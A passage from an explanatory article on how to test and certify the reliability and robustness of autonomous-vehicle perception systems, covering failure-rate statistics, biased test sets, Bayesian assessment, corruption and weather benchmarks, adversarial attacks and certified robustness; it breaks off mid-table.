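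The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a system that passes meets the limit. That probability also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the system met the limit.

### The same limit in software and on the road

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, applied this reasoning to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure with 10 copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

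Systems that people rarely need are easier to test because testers can skip the time between demands. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a test that takes 0.1 seconds per input would last over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that handles one input a month. This partly helps with testing an emergency brake. If a car has to brake for somebody once in 100 hours, a limit of one missed demand in 100 million hours becomes one in a million demands, so testers can replace the 300 million hours with 3 million demands. But a test made up only of demands doesn't measure needless braking.

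Another proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently of each other, two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that testers would have to prove the independence. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At lower failure rates, an experiment could not reveal the problem. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure. The same objection applies to using several pedestrian recognisers in one car, so developers cannot multiply the recognisers' miss rates without first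 proving independence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as data arrive. For an observer who begins with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

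$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. A shorter test is enough only for someone who already had strong reasons to trust the system.

Standards have not resolved this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although another part of the standard describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini mention a more cautious rule from the British nuclear industry, where engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer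 than 1 demand in 10,000. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a claim at that level takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible to test.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made the calculation for road mileage. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Kalra and Paddock started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This figure follows from the zero-failure rule, since 3 divided by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ is about 275 million. In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles, according to GlobalSpec.

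Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers takes even more driving. By a rough calculation, a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing any improvement with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the required distance ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

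### Why Pai's sample size is different

Pai calculates that a test of the sign detector needs 26,393 independent images. This is more than the 15,000 encounters above, although his limit on missed images is far looser than his limit on missed signs. The zero-failure rule is used to test whether a probability is below a limit, while Pai's calculation is used to determine how closely a measured error rate matches the true one.

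He sets the tolerance at 1.2 percentage points, half the margin between the 10% miss rate he requires in the test and the 12.4% that the safety limit permits, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 probability that the measured and true rates differ by more than that. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true average, then gives the number of images:

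$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{\ln 2{,}000}{2 \times 0.012^2} \approx 26{,}393$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. A network could miss 2,600 of these images and still pass. The result would confirm its miss rate per image but not the rate at which it misses signs.

The formula is unsuitable for testing missed signs directly. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, half the limit, it would require 380 million encounters, because the bound from Hoeffding's inequality is the same however rare failures are. Pai calls his figure pessimistic and suggests using the normal approximation instead, which would reduce the requirement to about 6,800 images for a true miss rate of 10%.

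Both figures count independent images, so it is safest to count only one image per encounter. A developer who recorded complete series from 26,393 separate encounters could also use that data for the test on missed signs, and would still meet that test's limit with one missed sign.

### When test images are not a random sample

All these calculations assume that testers draw their trials at random from the conditions of actual use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image collections almost never meet this assumption. Dataset builders usually choose classes, decide how many images to put in each, and fill them with whatever they can find or photograph. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and it gives reliable results only if the selection within each class is close to random.

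The detector described earlier misses everyone under an open umbrella. Photographers prefer dry days, so perhaps 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in the test set has an open umbrella, compared with 1 in 50 on the streets of a rainy city. The measured miss rate will be about 0.1%, while the true rate in that city is 2%. A test set ten times larger, collected the same way, would only bring the estimate closer to 0.1%.

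Goldman and Tsotsos express the problem as a formula for the mean squared error, the average squared difference between measured and true accuracy:

$$\text{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

$N$ is the number of possible images, $n$ the number in the test set, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the model's correctness over all images. The correlation $\rho$ measures whether images that the model gets right are more likely to enter the test set. In a random sample, the average of $\rho^2$ is about $1/N$, which cancels the $N$ in the formula, so the error shrinks as the test set grows. If the collectors favour easy images, $N$ no longer cancels. Testers cannot calculate $\rho$ from the test set, because it depends on the images they did not collect.

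There is good evidence that such bias is real. Goldman and Tsotsos cite experiments in which classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled by the same procedure as the originals. But their claim that testers would need at least half of all possible images to get within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy is too strong. It rests on a calculation that, with a correlation of 0.1, a sample of half of all images is no better than a random sample of 100. By their own bound, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.000003 for a billion images out of $10^{20}$, so the calculation does not apply to real test sets. They do show that a bias of unknown size can remain however many images testers add.

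A sample of 15,000 random encounters is enough whether there are a million possible images or $10^{400}$. The difficulty is drawing the encounters at random. Goldman and Tsotsos describe a hospital as one place where this is possible, because it can test a model on every X-ray it took in a year, provided that its X-rays change little from year to year. Applying the result to a neighbouring hospital also requires assuming that the two hospitals' X-rays are similar.

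The sensor above the workshop saw is in a similar position, because a developer can record every approach to a particular saw for several months. For cars, a developer can draw scenes at random from everything a fleet's cameras recorded. This gives a random sample of those roads in those months, but not of another city or the next winter. People or other instruments must also find the pedestrians in each scene, because the detector's own output leaves out everyone it missed.

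Stratified collection can correct part of the error. Testers divide the conditions into groups, measure the miss rate in each, and weight the results by how often each group occurs in use. If they know that 1 pedestrian in 50 has an open umbrella, they can correct the estimate from 0.1% to 2%. They can also collect difficult cases deliberately. Suppose glare affects 1 in 100 encounters with a sign and is allowed to cause half of the permitted misses, or 1 miss per 10,000 encounters. The system may then miss at most 1 sign in 100 in glare, which testers can check with 300 encounters in glare. A random collection would need about 30,000 encounters to include that many.

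Goldman and Tsotsos reply that the weights require a census or a good random sample, which hardly exists for images, and that weighting cannot remove bias within a group. The objection is weaker for weather, time of day and type of road, because developers can get their frequencies from public records or vehicle logs, but it remains strong for features that nobody thought to record. If the detector fails on umbrellas and the testers grouped their images only by rainfall, the correction works only if umbrellas are as common in their rainy photographs as on rainy streets.

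### What evidence from before the test can add

Developers normally have some reason to trust a system before they test it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without extensive precautions. He therefore asks how much confidence driving adds beyond what those precautions already support.

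Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for calculating this. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, which assessors can rarely justify. The conservative version asks them for only a few statements, such as "we are 90% confident that the system meets its design target". It then searches all the priors that fit these statements for the one that gives the least confidence after the test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a solution that, for $n$ trials without a failure, takes this form:

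$$C = \frac{a(1-t)^n}{a(1-t)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

$C$ is the lowest confidence that the failure probability is at most $b$, and $a$ is the confidence before the test that it is at most the stricter target $t$. In the worst case, a good system has a failure probability of $t$ and a bad one has a failure probability just above $b$, which makes them as hard to tell apart as possible.

For the sign detector, $b$ is 2 in 10,000. With a design target of 1 in 100,000, the formula requires these numbers of encounters without a missed sign for 95% confidence:

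| Confidence in the target before the test | Encounters required |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15,500 |
| 90% | 3,900 |
| 94% | 1,000 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs slightly more testing than the zero-failure rule requires, while one who starts at 90% needs about a quarter as much. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the starting figure is justified. Salako and Muhammad say that assessors can base this figure on independent tests, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems, and should repeat the calculation for every value they can defend.

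A development method's record alone rarely justifies high confidence in a new product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after $n$ successful products and no failures, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next product a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding, so reaching 90% takes eight successes. The estimate applies only if someone has verified each of those products at the required level and the new product is similar to the earlier ones. Prior evidence also does not correct for a biased test set, because the trials counted must still represent actual use.

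### When the log omits the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad used the same method to examine how the detail in a failure log affects a safety claim. Their mathematical study, published in August 2026, uses invented scenarios instead of field data. They consider a runtime monitor that either allows what an automated car's main driving system proposes or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm, but some logs record only that it failed.

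In the scenario, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails on no more than 1.09 decisions in 10 billion, and wants 95% confidence in a somewhat looser limit. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference. But suppose that it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore the assessor's confidence then varies enormously:

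| What the log records | What the assessor assumes beforehand | Further correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the monitor failed | A minimum rate for all failures together, or for each kind | About 10 billion |
| The kind of failure | Misses and false alarms each have a probability of at least $10^{-15}$ | About 10 trillion |
| The kind of failure | A minimum rate only for all failures together | No number is enough |

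The assessor with the less detailed log recovers confidence a thousand times faster because of the worst-case priors. An assessor who knows that the failure was a false alarm has to consider the possibility that a good monitor would hardly ever raise one, which would make the false alarm strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never raises false alarms, one false alarm reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later success can restore it.

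This last result reflects how little the assessor assumed and does not mean the monitor cannot be fixed. The other numbers are also too large to be practical, since 10 trillion decisions at ten a second would take more than 30,000 years. The comparison still gives developers a good reason to log misses and false alarms separately. If an old log does not separate them, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of the two and using the lowest result.

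They also tested the assumption that trials are independent. When they allowed for some doubt about independence in one scenario with no failures, the worst-case confidence rose at first as trials accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run without failure can mean that the system is good, or that the car has been driving in easy conditions throughout. An assessor who cannot rule out the second explanation gains little from more driving in the same conditions.

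### Testing again after retraining

Retraining can change how a network handles even familiar objects, so good test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a bad repair to ordinary software can do unlimited harm, and that testers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time without failure.

Frequent software updates are a serious problem for evidence from the road. If 100,000 customers each drive 25 hours a month and the manufacturer updates the software monthly, each version accumulates 2.5 million hours, less than 1% of the 300 million required. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the period between significant updates. Later forms of conservative Bayesian inference let an assessor carry over some earlier evidence, but only if the assessor can justify confidence that the change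 made the system no worse.

Recorded test sets are easier to reuse because a computer can quickly run a new network on 15,000 old encounters. However, the encounters are no longer a fair test if developers used the old version's failures to train the new one. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Suppose 20 successive versions all have a failure probability exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who releases the version that passed therefore needs a fresh test set to confirm the result.

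Repairs also add less reliability as a system improves. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system whose developers corrected a fault after every failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that caused failures most often had appeared first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

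### What simulation can add

Engineers can shorten tests of many physical products by overloading them, for example by running a motor hot until it fails. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that this works only when engineers understand how the product fails, which they rarely do for a neural network. Simulation is another way to save time. GlobalSpec's report on Kalra and Paddock's study lists it as a supplement to road testing, along with scenario testing and pilot studies.

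Computing time is not the main obstacle. If each simulated demand on the emergency brake takes ten seconds, 3 million demands take about a year on one computer, or a little over eight hours on 1,000. Developers can also simulate rare and dangerous situations, such as a person lying in the road, more often than they occur in real driving and then give them less weight in the result, but the estimate is correct only if they know the real frequencies.

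Simulation can also help testers decide whether an intervention was necessary. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, the recording does not show what would have happened if it had kept going. Salako and Muhammad describe how testers can reconstruct the scene from data recorded before the intervention and simulate the car without the intervention. Testers must also model how other people would have reacted, so the answer depends on the model and may be inconclusive.

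A simulator has the same weakness as a biased test set, because it contains only the conditions its developers put in. Suppose it omits the reflection of low sun on a wet road, which occurs in 1 real demand in 10,000, and the detector fails whenever this occurs. The true failure probability is then at least 100 times the limit of one in a million, but no number of simulated runs will reveal this. To show that dangerous conditions missing from the simulator occur in fewer than one real demand in a million, testers would need about 3 million real demands, the same number that simulation was meant to replace.

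## What robustness means and how it is measured

Robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays correct when something disturbs its input. A test set or simulator covers only some of the conditions a car will meet, so developers also measure how a detector performs when its input differs from its training data. Robustness means little unless the disturbance is specified, because a detector that copes well with rain may fail when an attacker alters a few pixels. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) lists changes of surroundings, corrupted images and deliberate attacks as separate weaknesses of learned models. Each needs its own measure, and researchers also estimate how often random disturbances cause an error.

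### Four measures of robustness

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, and $y$ is the correct label.

Accuracy under natural corruption is the average accuracy on test images to which developers have added blur, artificial rain or sensor noise:

$$A_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{CS}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{s=1}^{S} A_{c,s}$$

$C$ is the number of corruption types, $S$ is the number of severity levels, and $A_{c,s}$ is the share of images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$ that the model classifies correctly.

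Accuracy under distribution shift is the accuracy on images from a different setting, such as a northern city in winter for a detector that learned in a sunny one:

$$A_Q = P_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

$Q$ is the population of images and correct labels in the new setting. A corruption test changes known images in a known way, while a new setting can change people's clothes, road markings, light and the camera at once.

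Worst-case accuracy within a bounded perturbation counts an image as correct only if no permitted change to it produces an error:

$$A_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\varepsilon$ is the limit on its size, and the bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually measure the size of $\delta$ as either the largest change to any single value in the image or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

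The probability of error under random perturbation is the chance that a disturbance drawn at random makes the classifier err:

$$e(x) = P_{\delta\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)$$

$D$ describes how often each disturbance occurs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) use the opposite quantity, the probability of a correct label in a small region around an image. They require the label to be correct because a classifier that labels every picture "dog" never changes its output but is useless. The region must also be small enough that the correct label is the same throughout.

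A detector can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. In this invented example, two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 images of people under the same range of disturbances.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which no disturbance causes a miss | 0 | 900 |
| Share of disturbances that cause a miss on each remaining image | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 90% |
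| Probability of a miss under a random disturbance | 0.0001% | 5% |

Replacing A with B would raise worst-case accuracy by 90 percentage points but make random misses 50,000 times as frequent. Dong and colleagues argue that developers can seldom rule out every error in a region, and seldom need to, so they should instead show that errors are rare enough. That is sensible for dust and sensor noise, for which A is clearly better, but not for deliberate attacks like the taped speed limit sign described earlier.

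### Corruption suites

A corruption suite is a program that applies a set of corruptions, each at several levels of severity, to every image in a test set. The correct labels stay the same, so testers can compare the results directly with those for the clean images. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, built a suite of 59 corruptions from three existing collections, including 16 that imitate failures of real cameras and their electronics. Applying the suite at five severities to 5,000 photographs produces almost 1.5 million altered images for each detector to process. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies the same method to real road footage, with 12 corruptions at five severities.

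Corruptions at the same severity level can change an image by very different amounts. Becker and colleagues measured how much each corruption changes the pixels, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is lower for stronger changes. In one widely used collection, fog at level 3 scored 12.3 decibels and JPEG compression at level 3 scored 26.7, so the fog caused about 28 times as much squared pixel error. A higher level of the same corruption can also change the pixels less. An elastic distortion scored 14.4 decibels at level 1 and 18.7 at level 3.

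Becker and colleagues point out that pixel error does not show how hard a picture is for a detector. An average score over all corruptions and severity levels depends on how the test suite's designers set those levels. It also gives a rare camera fault the same weight as ordinary rain, so it cannot replace a failure rate based on the operational profile. Results may not carry over even between similar corruptions. A detector that copes with artificial blur may still fail when the car's movement blurs the picture.

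Averages can also hide poor results for the class that matters most. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a method for making detectors that use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, more robust. The researchers corrupted recorded frames in six ways at severity 4 of 5. Average precision under corruption rose in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object class. For cars in one dataset, it rose from 61.0 to 64.4 out of 100 with one detector and from 62.2 to 67.1 with another. The exception was one detector's score for pedestrians, which fell from 4.19 to 3.87. With scores that low, the detector is not much use for finding pedestrians in corrupted data, with or without the method.

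Lohn made an earlier attempt, in 2020, to trace how accuracy falls as images differ more from the training data. He took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. He altered them in ten ways at ten strengths, using blur, noise, darkening, brightening and obstructions, and ran five networks on them without retraining. Those networks are now about ten years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

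Accuracy mostly fell gradually. Under one kind of blur it fell almost in a straight line, then levelled off well above the rate for random guessing. The networks had different weaknesses. Inception, for example, performed comparatively well with noise but badly with changes in brightness. All five networks lost more accuracy to many small obstructions, like snowflakes, than to one large obstruction covering the same share of the picture.

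Lohn saw a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 3.1% of words wrong in one set of texts read aloud, compared with 5.0% for people. In recordings with real background noise, it got 21.6% wrong, compared with 11.8% for people.

Lohn concluded that learned models are less brittle than their reputation suggests. However, average accuracy declines gradually only because different images fail at different strengths of alteration. The classifier gets each altered image either right or wrong, and a detector may miss some pedestrians as soon as the image is slightly blurred. He suggested that certifiers estimate how often each degree of departure from the training data occurs and set an acceptable failure rate for each.

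### Data from new places and conditions

To test robustness to distribution shift, developers collect and label pictures from places, seasons or cameras that the training data did not include. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 pictures of clear days from one driving dataset, BDD100K, and tested them on 3,134 pictures of fog, rain, snow and night from another, ACDC.

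They scored each detector by its mean average precision for cars, buses, trucks and people. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The drop is the share of the clear-weather score that a detector loses:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clear}} - \text{score}_{\text{weather}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clear}}}$$

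The last column below gives the average score over the four difficult conditions as a share of the clear-weather score.

| Detector | Clear score | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 73% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 75% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 75% |
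| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 80% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 69% |

All five detectors did much worse at night, but the size of the drop needs careful interpretation because the score gives the four classes equal weight. The night pictures contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. Buses and trucks account for about 73% of YOLO11m's drop, though its score for people also fell, by 35%.

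The miss rates are more useful for safety. YOLO11m missed 45% of the labelled people in clear weather and 64% at night. Many of the missed people may have been too far away to matter for braking, but the study does not separate people by distance.

Mahin and colleagues' design does not isolate the effect of the weather, although they say it does. The dataset changed along with the weather, and they had no clear-weather test pictures from ACDC for comparison. The fog results suggest that the change of dataset matters. All five detectors scored higher for buses in fog than in clear weather, which is hard to attribute to the fog itself, though the fog pictures contain only 23 buses.

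The study also shows why the share retained is a poor basis for choosing a detector. Faster R-CNN retained the largest share, but YOLO11m scored higher in every condition, including night. At night, Faster R-CNN missed slightly fewer people (61% compared with 64%), but 69% of its reports of people were false, compared with 26% for YOLO11m. A developer would have to decide how to weigh missed people against false reports, and could not use a robustness index to do so.

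### Testing with attacks

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so testers estimate worst-case accuracy with attacks, which are programs that search for a harmful change. The simplest attack calculates the gradient of the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a change in each value of the image. The attack then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss:

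$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Stronger attacks change the image in many steps and bring it back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. Some attacks use only the network's outputs and need no access to its internals. The book chapter *Visual adversarial attacks and defenses* distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label.

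A simplified example shows why attacks find errors that random noise does not. A colour image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels has 4.32 million values, so it can change in 4.32 million independent directions. Suppose the boundary between "person" and "nobody" is flat and the shortest change that crosses it has length $R$. Random noise spreads over all the directions, and only one leads straight to the boundary. The noise must therefore be about $\sqrt{4{,}320{,}000} \times R$ long, or roughly 2,000 times $R$, before it typically moves the image a distance of $R$ towards or away from the boundary.

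When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. Testers therefore run a standard set of different attacks and count an image as correct only if the detector gets it right under every attack. If two attacks each fool the detector on 30% of images, with no overlap, its accuracy is 70% against either attack alone and 40% against both.

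The survey by Meyers and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters. They ran eight attacks against networks with many defences, such as adding noise to the training images or rounding the network's output scores. The test images came from two collections of tiny pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. No defence improved accuracy against every attack, and every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images. They also cite Croce and Hein, who found that most defences did worse against attacks that their developers had not tested them against.

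Accuracy can be misleading if it excludes images for which a network gives no answer. In an emergency braking system, giving no answer about a pedestrian can be as dangerous as giving a wrong one. One defence in the survey withheld an answer whenever the network's confidence was below 50%, and the team excluded those images when calculating its accuracy. This gave it the highest accuracy of all the defences, but its failure rate was higher than the undefended network's because it left objects undetected.

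In his thesis, Meyers summarises the survey as showing that common robustness metrics are "poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance". The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that accuracy against one attack is a poor guide to accuracy against another. The team attacked 100 digital images per model, so the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points either way. They did not test printed signs or cameras. The attacks were also limited to ten iterations, so a determined attacker might do more damage than the survey measured.

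### Sampling and formal proof

The probability of error under random perturbation is the easiest of the four measures to estimate. Testers draw disturbances at random, apply them and count the errors. The zero-failure rule also applies, so showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one disturbance in a million causes a miss takes about 3 million disturbed copies of each image. Dong and colleagues estimate the probability of error in actual use by weighting the result for each region by how often inputs fall in it.

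Sampling cannot show that no harmful change exists, but formal verification sometimes can. A verifier treats the network as a set of equations and checks whether any input in a given region leads to a different answer. A toy detector with two inputs shows the principle. It reports a person when $3a - 2b$ is above zero, and for one image $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, so the score is 1.0. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is

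$$3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The score stays above zero, so no permitted change can make the detector miss this person. For a limit of $\varepsilon$, the lowest score is $1 - 5\varepsilon$, so the proof works for any limit below 0.2.

Real networks are much harder to verify. Many of their units pass on a value if it is positive and return zero otherwise, so each unit that could do either doubles the number of cases. Fifty such units give about $10^{15}$ combinations. Verifiers can rule out many of these together, but Dong and colleagues say exact methods are limited mainly by the size of the model and its input. Mohseni and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, but note that simple models with few sensor inputs avoid much of the difficulty. Formal proof is therefore more promising for a small model in an edge device than for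 a car's camera network.

Even a proof of robustness covers only the region around one image. Proving that a detector finds a particular pedestrian despite small changes in every pixel does not show that it will find a different pedestrian, or the same one in heavy rain.

### A certified radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than the following radius can alter that answer:

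$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the top class, and $p_B$ is the probability for the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For noise of 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.99 and a runner-up probability of 0.01, the radius is

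$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\big(2.326 - (-2.326)\big) \approx 1.16$$

If the boundary is flat and 99% of the noisy copies fall on the "person" side, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from the original input, a distance of $2.326 \times 0.5 = 1.16$. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape.

A radius of 1.16 is small if image values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a total distance of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1.16 alters each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The noise is heavy, and the network has to recognise the person despite it 99% of the time.

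Testers must also estimate the probabilities. If the network returns "person" for all 300 noisy copies of an image, they can be 95% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. At ten images a second, the network must run 3,000 times a second. Raising the bound on $p_A$ to 0.9999 takes 30,000 copies per image and extends the radius only to 1.86. A certified answer may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius.

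### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview and sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical, with field trials among the empirical methods. Part 2, a full standard from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. It covers properties such as stability, meaning that the network's answer stays the same throughout a defined range of inputs, and sensitivity, meaning how far the output can move when the input changes. The series gives developers a shared vocabulary and procedure, but leaves them to decide how much robustness their product needs.

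### Whether small changes matter on the road

Lohn considers vulnerability to attack partly separate from certification. He points out that an enthusiast can easily drain a car's brake fluid, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason, and the law deters people from doing it. Mohseni and colleagues also treat attacks as a security issue, not a safety issue.

Meyers and colleagues disagree, arguing that dust, lens flare or low light could accidentally produce the kind of noise an attacker would choose. They base their upper bound on failures in ordinary use on this argument. Such an accident is unlikely for very small changes, because random noise rarely points in the harmful direction. Meyers and colleagues concede that not every disturbance makes an error more likely, and place the true failure rate between the ordinary test result and the result under attack. For the invented Detector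 A, that range would run from almost 0% to 100%, which is too wide to guide a decision.

An attacker who wants to change every pixel slightly needs access to the digital image inside the car. Anyone with that access could remove a pedestrian from the image altogether. Without it, an attacker can alter only the scene in front of the camera, and the alteration has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

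Early experiments on this point gave conflicting results. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the network still recognised altered stop signs in most pictures taken from different distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers to work under varying conditions. On a real stop sign, they produced the chosen wrong label in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers attacked a classifier they had trained themselves, not the system in a car on sale.

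Tests on commercial cars are more informative. In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera in some older Teslas read it as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than the academic results suggested.

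One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. An attack meant to hide a stop sign then has to succeed in every image until the car has passed. The same memory could help an attacker make the car detect a sign that is not there, because a single success might be enough.

Physical attacks on cars are therefore possible, but worst-case accuracy under tiny pixel changes is a poor measure of resistance to them, because stickers and tape make large changes to a small part of the picture. Tape that turns 100 white pixels black produces a change of length 17, about 15 times the certified radius of 1.16, so a network with that certificate could still misread a taped sign. To find out whether it would, developers have to drive the complete car towards altered signs at different speeds and in different light.

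## What a robustness evaluation should establish before deployment

Developers need more than a robustness score to decide whether to release a detector. If a detector keeps 75% of its clear-weather score in fog, rain, snow and darkness, someone still has to decide whether 75% is enough. An assessor can accept or refuse a claim only if it specifies the conditions, the type of error, the maximum error rate and the confidence level. For example, developers might claim with 95% confidence that, on the roads and in the weather they designed the car for, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 people for whom the car must brake.

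### Weighting errors by how often conditions occur

In 2021 Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a reliability model that combines robustness measurements into one probability of error in use. Dong and colleagues, from the same research group, extended it to images and robots. The model divides all possible inputs into cells, estimates how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the classifier errs there, and adds up the products:

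$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability that the classifier errs on the next input, $m$ is the number of cells, $\text{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability of an error within that cell. The $\text{Op}_i$ values form the operational profile.

In this invented example, the developers of the pedestrian detector use only three cells and count encounters with people instead of single images.

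| Condition | Share of encounters | Probability of a miss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Dry night | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
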